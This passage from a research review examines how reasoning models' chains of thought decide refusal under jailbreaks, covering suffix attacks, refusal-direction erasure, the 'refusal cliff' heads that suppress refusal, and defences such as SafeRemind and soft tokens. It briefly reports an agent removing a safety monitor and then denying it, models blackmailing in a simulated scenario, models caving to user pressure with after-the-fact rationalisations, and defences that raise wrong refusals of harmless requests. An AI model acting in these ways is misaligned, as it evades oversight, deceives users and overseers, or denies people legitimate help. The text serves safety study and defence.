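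The team then compared how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied within one chain. Suppose a model writes two chains for the same prompt, always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The scores within each chain are identical, so their standard deviation is 0. Across both chains, half the scores are 0 and half are 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. In this case, whether the model refuses depends entirely on which chain it wrote.

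| Model | Average score | Variation across all answers | Variation within a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in every model. Part of this drop is a statistical artefact. If a single answer out of 25 differs from the rest by chance, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all answers but averages only 0.08 within chains. But chance can't explain the clearest cases. For one request about identity theft, the Llama-based model refused all ten times after each of three chains and complied all ten times after each of the other two.

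All five chains started from the same prompt and therefore the same activations, so only the text of the chain can have made the outcomes differ. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can cause refusal or compliance, though the cause might be a single phrase rather than the chain's argument. When a prompt gets the same outcome every time, we can't tell whether the model decided beforehand or reasoned its way to the same verdict each time.

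### A decision in the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which a chain of thought settles the outcome by cutting chains off after each sentence and having the model write ten new continuations. The outcome is settled once all ten continuations lead to the same one. *Thought Branches* (2025) recommends this kind of resampling because one can't tell from a single chain which of its sentences had any influence. In its tests of models that resorted to blackmail in a simulated scenario, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the models did.

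Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method to 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome clearly depended on the chain. The continuations often agreed after just one sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but came to agree gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20b.

Small differences in the first sentence of the chain could determine whether the DeepSeek model refused. When the chain began by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.00. When it began as though the model itself were trying to work out how someone might do it, the average was 0.98. The same two openings gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same teacher. In the published examples, openings that mention a user mostly lead to refusal, perhaps because they present the task as a request that the model can decline.

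Choosing between two such openings is hardly deliberation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of reasoning without its full function. Their comparison can't establish this, because gpt-oss-20b is also more than twice as large as the distilled models and had explicit safety training that they lacked.

### What the activations predict before the reasoning

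For most prompts, whether the model will refuse is already fairly predictable when its reasoning begins. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal in the final answer from the activation at the first token of the reasoning. In four models, the probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The text of that token predicted almost nothing. When they trained probes on the prompt itself, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

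They also cut chains off after 20% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement as

4*q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of refusals, so an even split gives 1 and full agreement gives 0. The average was below 0.2 in every model, about what one would see if 5% of the answers differed from the rest.

The later text could still look like deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Most of these switches (71 to 92%, depending on the model) had no detectable effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation seems to occur, but rarely.

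These findings are compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results. A probe can be accurate across thousands of prompts because most lead to a consistent outcome, while they traced the decision in prompts where the outcome varied. An accurate prediction also doesn't mean the model has already decided. If reasoning about a certain kind of request reliably ends in refusal, a probe that detects that kind of request will predict the refusal even though the reasoning produces the refusal.

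An intervention study, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), is more informative. It examined decisions about whether to use a tool, which a probe could sometimes read before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the decision direction reversed the choice in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought then often justified the new choice. If an attack shifted a model towards compliance before it started to reason, the model might therefore go on to write a plausible argument for complying. That argument would be a result of the attack and not the way it worked.

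### Reminders during the reasoning

If real deliberation is rare, a developer could try to prompt it. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that models often questioned themselves in chains that ended safely, for example by asking whether a request broke the rules, but almost never did so in chains that ended unsafely. Their defence, SafeRemind, inserts such questions when the model becomes unusually certain of its next token, which they interpret as a sign that it is committing to a course of action. SafeRemind raised the share of safe replies to a standard set of harmful requests from 53% to 90% in one distilled DeepSeek model and from 67% to 98% in another.

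When Ri and colleagues tested SafeRemind on other models, much of the benefit came from refusing more requests of every kind. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but wrong refusals rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. Its reasoning chains also switched less often between compliance and refusal. The inserted questions seem to have pushed this model towards refusal without making it weigh requests more carefully.

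### The first token of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a weakness at the start of the chain of thought. They compared three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They computed refusal directions from the chat models and measured how far each model's activations extended along those directions at each token.

On harmful requests, the paired models looked fairly similar while they read the prompt. At the first token they wrote, the chat model's activation along the refusal directions stayed high while the reasoning model's dropped sharply. The gap widened in all three pairs, but much less in the 7-billion-parameter pair.

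The team then forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety". The attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion one. Adding the refusal direction at that one position, without changing the word, reduced the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%. Longer safety phrases did not consistently work better than the single word.

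The start of the chain is clearly a good place to influence the outcome, but the drop may not mean that the model has lost a decision to refuse. The models began the vast majority of chains with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused, and the 8-billion-parameter model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. A chat model that is going to refuse does so in its first few words, but a reasoning model is only starting to think by then, so its activation along a refusal direction would probably be lower whatever it goes on to decide.

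Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained a soft token for the first position and left the rest of the model unchanged. They tested it on GCG suffixes and plain requests, and the table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Plain requests: original | Plain requests: soft token | GCG: original | GCG: soft token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3% | 2.2% | 62.0% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2% | 4.8% | 64.5% | 16.0% |
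| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0.0% | 43.5% | 8.3% |

The soft token cut attack success by at least 90% on plain requests and by 59 to 81% on requests with suffixes. A better start to the reasoning can therefore defeat many suffixes, but not all. Some of the protection comes from general caution, since wrong refusals rose in all three models, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the worst case.

Yang, Yu and colleagues think the remaining jailbreaks succeed because they weaken the model's recognition of harm before the reasoning begins. That would be corruption, but they didn't measure whether this weakening occurs. A suffix could also keep affecting later parts of the reasoning, where a repair to the first token may have little influence.

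### Refusal in the activations and in the text

Erasing the refusal direction removes refusals less reliably in reasoning models than in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the template tokens before the reasoning and another from the reasoning itself. They erased each version from the four models and tested 24 prompts that all four normally refused. The average compliance score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the version.

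The erasure also damaged the models' general ability. Their scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. In gpt-oss-20b, erasing the version of the direction taken from the template tokens left about 40% of chains unfinished. The two versions were generally not very similar, so no single direction seems to control refusal both before and during the reasoning.

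In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. With the original chain of thought in place, this reversed only 39% of refusals. Removing the chain raised the figure to 70%, so the chain had been helping to maintain the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain while they steered it, 94% of refusals reversed. With the new chain in place, 48% of this effect remained after the steering stopped.

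A suffix most resembles the setup in which the model writes a new chain under steering, because both the suffix and the steering are present during the reasoning and the answer. But steering intervenes much more directly than a suffix does, so the percentages may not carry over.

In examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues published from gpt-oss-20b, an internal change altered the model's written reasoning. Before they erased the refusal direction, the model quickly identified a request about an illegal drug laboratory as forbidden and refused. Afterwards, it reasoned that the user might be a scientist asking about a research facility, and it complied. This false premise was a consequence of the erasure, since the experimenters had changed only the refusal direction and given the model no false information. The chain by itself still looks like corruption, because a false premise leads to a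 wrong verdict.

This makes a chain of thought harder to use as evidence of corruption, because an argument for complying that appears in the chain may not be what caused the model to comply.

### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model can also lose its decision to refuse after it finishes reasoning. Reasoning models close the chain of thought with fixed tokens, much like the template tokens that refusal depends on in ordinary chat models. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens at these tokens.

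They trained a probe to predict refusal from the final activation before the answer, using harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. They then ran the probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In well-aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high until the end. In poorly aligned ones, it rose to a similar level and stayed there through the reasoning, then fell sharply at the closing tokens, and the model complied. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

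The high readings during the reasoning suggest that these models had detected the danger. The probe may partly detect harmful content, since harm and refusal always occurred together in its training data. It was also trained only on the last position, so its readings earlier in the chain are less certain. Whether the probe detects refusal, harm or both, a signal that normally accompanies refusal was present during the reasoning and missing just before the answer.

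To find the cause, the team ran each attention head's output at the closing tokens through the probe separately. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. With all heads active, the two small DeepSeek models they tested most closely gave harmful answers to almost a third of plain harmful requests. Yin, Leong and colleagues warn that the same heads may serve other purposes and that a model can compensate for missing ones, so they treat the result more as evidence about the mechanism than as a practical defence.

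They also cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing tokens early, which shrank the cliff and made the models refuse more often. Longer reasoning therefore made these models more likely to comply, whereas it made o1 less likely to comply with clearly forbidden requests.

This seems to conflict with Yang, Meier and colleagues' finding that, in one of the same DeepSeek models, removing the chain makes refusal easier to reverse. The results probably differ because a chain can support either refusal or compliance, and they started from refusals that the chain had helped produce, while the cliff occurs when the model goes on to comply.

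Yin, Leong and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training examples. They scored each example by

highest refusal score during the reasoning − final refusal score

and fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest difference, out of about 40,000. Attack success on plain harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one DeepSeek model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Using the full set lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%. Such a small amount of training would hardly be enough if the models had no ability to recognise these requests. It is less clear that choosing examples by their cliff matters, since STAR-1's 1,000 examples, which weren't chosen that way, brought the same two models below 0.5% on a different set of harmful requests in Yang, Yu and colleagues' tests.

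### Sound reasoning and a wrong answer

The refusal cliff is a loss that a probe detects in the activations. A similar loss is visible in the text when the written reasoning reaches the right conclusion but the answer contradicts it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied this with quiz questions instead of harmful requests. After a model answered, they challenged it for eight more rounds, for example by asking whether it was sure, claiming to be an expert or suggesting a wrong answer.

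In one exchange, the model correctly answered a question about where in the throat tonsil tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and settled on the correct one, C, but then answered D.

They measured how common this was by checking whether the model's reasoning was still right in the first round in which its answer to a question became wrong. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was still right in 34 of 67 such cases (50.7%). With thinking switched off, any reasoning it wrote was still right in only 23 of 179 (12.8%). Across five sizes of Qwen3, they put the difference between the two modes at 40.8 percentage points, ranging from 14 to 67 points at individual sizes.

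Qwen3-32B gave in on 12.0% of the general-knowledge questions with thinking and on 30.1% without it, so the gap doesn't mean that thinking made the model less reliable. Thinking mainly prevented failures in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer rose only from 23 to 34. Some gap is also expected because text that runs straight into an answer has less opportunity to contradict it than a separate chain of thought does.

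Li and colleagues checked the label with GPT-4o, which read the same conclusion from the reasoning in 86% of these cases, found no clear conclusion in 13% and disagreed in 1%. After the reasoning ended and just before the answer, the correct option was the most likely next token in 84% of the cases, with an average probability of 0.82, yet the model gave a wrong answer. Random sampling may account for some of this, since it passes over an option with a probability of 0.82 almost one time in five. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's attention returns to a wrong answer the user suggested, because the failures were concentrated in rounds with such a suggestion. They examined only output probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

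Generating the answer again and requiring it to match the reasoning made results worse on the general-knowledge questions. It corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and spoiled 56%. By then the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong option, and the new answer often gave that option instead.

These cases fit the form of bypass in which the model reaches a sound verdict but its answer doesn't follow it, as when o1 correctly worked out 259 and then answered 42. Producing them required no search and no access to the model's internals. But they are not the usual pattern for harmful requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning turns harmful, its answer tends to become more harmful too.

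### What a suffix could exploit

A suffix could act on the first words of the reasoning, on the rest of the chain or on the tokens that close it. The most important of these positions probably depends on the model.

In the distilled DeepSeek models, a suffix might need to change only the first sentence of the reasoning. That would be bypass, because the model would comply without having weighed the request, even if it then wrote several paragraphs of apparent reasoning. The GCG results with the soft token support this possibility, since changing only the first token of the reasoning stopped most of the suffixes that had worked.

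The same approach should be less effective against gpt-oss-20b, where the outcome develops gradually over the whole chain of thought. A suffix would have to influence many sentences or act at the end. This may be one reason Tan and colleagues' gradient searches rarely succeeded against that model, although its safety training could explain the low success rate equally well.

In models with a refusal cliff, a suffix might target the closing tokens. Some attention heads in these models already suppress refusal, and a suffix that strengthened them could make the model comply despite reaching a correct verdict. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied act in much the same way on the template tokens of ordinary chat models. But Yin, Leong and colleagues tested only plain requests and readable jailbreaks, so their results don't show that suffixes use these heads.

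Swapping reasoning chains between runs, as Chen and colleagues did with mathematics problems, would separate these possibilities. An experimenter could run the model without a suffix, take a chain that ends in refusal, add a successful suffix to the prompt, and have the model write only the answer. If the model complied, the suffix could override a correct decision to refuse without changing the reasoning. If the model refused, the suffix must work by changing the chain. Resampling from successive sentences would then show whether that change happens in the opening words or through a longer argument.

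## Whether a stated rule still governs a model under attack

A reasoning model can conclude that it should refuse and then comply, as happens at the refusal cliff. So even a rule that a model states correctly may not determine what it does.

Models state three kinds of commitments. The first is a rule from training, which the model can recite in any conversation. The second is a rule in the prompt, such as an instruction from the company that runs a chatbot. The third is a position the model took earlier in the conversation, such as a previous answer.

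A suffix can't change a rule stored in the model's weights, but it can interfere with recalling and applying the rule, which the model has to do each time. A rule in the prompt usually comes before the suffix, so the suffix can change only how strongly later tokens draw on the rule, not the activations at the rule's own tokens. A stance the model took earlier in the conversation is the least secure, because a model should sometimes give up such a stance when the user offers a good reason.

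### Training a model to recall written policy

Older training methods use a written safety policy only to decide which answers to reward. The model never sees the policy and has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text itself, in these steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant parts of the policy, and have it write chains of thought that refer to the policy, followed by answers.
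3. Discard the poor examples, using a second model that can read the policy, and delete the policy from the prompts that remain.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples. The policy is now missing from the prompt but still present in the reasoning, so the model has to learn to recall it.
5. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the second model supplying the reward.

In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for help hiding from the police and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses.

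OpenAI found that o1 struck a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. These models are all from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The comparison also can't show how much the method contributed, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways.

The best evidence on suffixes comes from gpt-oss-20b, which had similar training. Tan and colleagues' gradient searches rarely defeated it, so a learned rule can evidently resist suffixes well, though not perfectly.

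### A rule that governs some replies and not others

A model may learn to reason about a policy without the policy reliably governing its answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models on policy-based reasoning written by other models. The trained models learned this style of reasoning, but even their unsafe replies usually contained some of it.

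When the team sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe reply produced safe ones more than half the time. For these models, a stated rule predicts how often they will refuse, but not what they will do on a particular occasion. That matters if an attacker can try again. If a rule governs 95% of replies to some jailbreak, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 20 attempts is

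1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe replies to behaviour the models had before this training. They ran each reply through the model from before and after the training and compared the activations at the last token. The activations were more similar for unsafe replies than for safe ones. Generating eight replies and choosing the one with the largest difference reduced attack success by 28 to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The old behaviour seems to survive alongside the new. The training may instead have changed refusals more than other text, which would make any helpful answer look more like the original model's.

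Choosing the reply the model was most certain of raised attack success by 46 to 87% compared with choosing at random, so a confident reply from these models was not evidence that they were following the policy.

These failures could be bypass or corruption. The unsafe replies contain reasoning, but Pathmanathan and Huang didn't measure how often that reasoning reached the right verdict.

### OpenAI's current rules

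In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged.

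That order affects what counts as a failure. Users may explicitly override many rules, and context alone can override the weakest ones. Only the Spec can set rules at the highest level, called root level. A suffix is part of the user's message, so a model that treats it as an instruction and drops a rule users may change has done what the Spec allows, but if the suffix makes the model drop a root-level rule, that rule has failed.

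Mowshowitz also quotes a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This rule protects against one form of corruption, in which a false belief that nothing is real makes a harmful action seem acceptable.

The Spec describes OpenAI's aims and is not evidence of how its models behave under attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that, by OpenAI's own account, its models still fall short of the Spec in some ways, and that the company is trying out other ways to train them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A model can therefore give a false account of its own conduct as well as of its rules.

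### A rule written into the prompt

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested whether a written rule protects a model against a strong gradient attack. The attack altered images, not text. McDonald, Lei and their co-authors compared three models from the same family that take images and text as input. LLaVA had no training on attacked images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot.

Each model had to describe a photograph with an insult printed on it. The attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained a rule that text in the image must not influence the answer. The experimenters began the reply with a correct description of the photograph, so the model could obey the rule by adding nothing more.

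They measured the attacker's loss,

−log *p*(insult | image, prompt, start of reply)

which is higher when the attack is further from succeeding. The table gives averages of two runs.

| Model | Rule in the prompt | Loss after 100 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | Yes | 2.9 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | No | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| FARE | Yes | 9.3 | 7.2 |
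| Delta2 | No | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Delta2 | Yes | 21.2 | 21.1 |

The rule didn't protect LLaVA at all. LLaVA did worse with the rule than without it, but its results varied so much between the two runs that the difference may be chance. By the end, the rule had made almost no difference to FARE. For Delta2, it raised the final loss from 12.4 to 21.1. If that loss is a total over the whole insult, the rule made the insult about 6,000 times less likely.

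The strong protection required the training, the rule and a reply that began by complying with the rule. When the experimenters didn't begin the reply, the rule protected none of the models, not even Delta2. When they began it with random tokens, the rule raised Delta2's final loss only from 11.3 to 12.3.

### Why the rule helped only one model

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* explains this with the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, written rules and extra reasoning help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model has to make sense of an input before it can apply a rule to it, so the rule helps little if the attack has scrambled the model's representation of the image.

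Another experiment tested this by asking for the shape of a ball while the attacker tried to make the model answer "Cube". The prompt could include a true description of the ball and an instruction to trust that description over the image. With the instruction and five copies of the description, the attack on Delta2 took 63.2 steps on average, compared with 25.4 without them. For FARE, the average rose only from 6.7 to 9.2. When the attacker was limited to smaller changes to the image, closer to FARE's training, FARE's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2. The benefit therefore depended on how far the attack departed from the training data, not just on the model.

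Successful attacks on LLaVA only had to add noise, and a person would still see a ball. Attacks on Delta2 succeeded only if they made the ball look like a cube, and the cube had to be more convincing when the prompt contained the instruction.

Both look like corruption, because the attack falsifies what the model takes the image to show. Given an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, LLaVA described a person swimming. The experimenters passed this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to classify the image, and it chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Delta2's description still mentioned a black bird, possibly a duck. With that description, Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort, so extra reasoning helped only when the description kept enough accurate detail.

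Greater model size does not make up for a lack of this training. Asking for a written description before the answer raised Delta2's accuracy on attacked images from 62% to 73%, but raised the larger Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

### From images to suffixes

The pixel changes in these experiments scramble the image the model has to judge, while a suffix leaves the request's text and activations intact, so the two aren't exactly comparable. LLaVA may have failed because it couldn't tell what the picture showed, but a chat model under a suffix attack usually understands the request well enough to answer it.

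The part of the hypothesis most likely to carry over is that a written rule works only if the model can still apply it during the attack. Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token results provide some support, since a handful of unrestricted soft tokens almost always overrode the instruction to ignore them. They also consider applying rules in unfamiliar cases one of four conditions necessary for reasoning to help.

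Researchers could test the hypothesis on text with the models that Yu and colleagues trained to refuse without the refusal direction. They would attack these models and the originals with new suffixes, with and without a written rule in the prompt. If the hypothesis holds, the rule should help the retrained models more than the originals. The attacker's loss would be a better measure than the success rate, which is already so low in the retrained models that the rule could lower it only slightly.

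### A position under conversational pressure

Ordinary conversation can also make a model abandon an earlier statement. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They challenged each correct answer eight times, much as they did in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. In some challenges they insulted the model, and in others they claimed that most people disagreed with its answer.

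The table shows how the models did on the questions they had first answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of those questions on which the model switched to a wrong answer at least once.

| Model | Average accuracy under pressure | Switched at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 97.7% | 6.5% |
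| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude-4.5 | 86.3% | 52.3% |

Eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a chain of thought, on a measure that penalises early mistakes most. Claude-4.5 was the exception, even though it started with the most correct answers. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the ranking may no longer hold. The results still show that being able to reason doesn't by itself make a model keep a correct answer.

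Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. In one example, Grok-4.1 correctly named the skin as the body's largest organ. When the user proposed the liver, the model agreed, explaining that the liver would be the largest if they were considering only internal organs. Nobody had mentioned that restriction before the model used it to justify its new answer.

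This looks like corruption because the argument now supports the wrong answer, but Grok-4.1 gave that answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused it. Li and colleagues describe such explanations as rationalisations after the fact. The published transcripts include only the visible replies, not the hidden reasoning, where the change may have begun. The Qwen3 results in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* showed that conversational pressure can change the answer with or without changing the reasoning.

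Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to self-doubt and social conformity. But they categorized most failures by the challenge that preceded them, and five of the eight challenges belonged to these two categories. The figure therefore reflects the design of the test more than the causes of the failures.

They also tried to stabilise GPT-5.1 by adding a confidence score to each of its earlier answers. The scores, calculated from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, clustered around 93.5% and barely predicted whether an answer was correct. Random scores worked slightly better than real ones, with average accuracy of 98.9% versus 98.3%.

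### What bypass and corruption mean for someone relying on a model

Suppose a company asks a model whether it will help with some dangerous task, and the model correctly states that its rules forbid this. If a suffix bypasses the model's deliberation, the statement can still be sincere, in that it reflects the rule the model normally follows. The suffix hasn't changed that rule, and without the suffix the model would refuse again. But the statement doesn't predict what the model will do when the suffix is present. To find that out, the company would have to attack the model and count how often it complies. Asking more questions about the rule wouldn't help, because the model's answers were already correct.

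If the model correctly concludes that it should refuse but complies anyway, a monitor that reads both its reasoning and its answer could catch the conflict. If the suffix prevents deliberation altogether, there is no conclusion to compare with the answer, but the same model might still judge the request correctly if given it without the suffix.

Corruption is harder than bypass to detect by comparing a model's statements with its behavior, because the two agree. The model may still state the rule accurately but misjudge whether it applies, and its justification for the answer can rest on the same false premise. A person who trusted the model because its explanation was consistent would be misled by both the answer and the explanation.

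On the other hand, an outsider can check a premise and see, for example, that the question about the largest organ wasn't limited to internal organs. Pointing out the mistake may correct the answer if the premise caused it, but not if the model produced the premise to fit a decision that the attack had already changed. The model gpt-oss-20b produced a premise of the second kind after experimenters erased its refusal direction.

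In both cases, it is safer to have a separate model check the answer against the rule, as long as that model is given neither the suffix nor the first model's reasoning. An attacker would then have to get the first model to write a rule-breaking answer that the checker wrongly approves.
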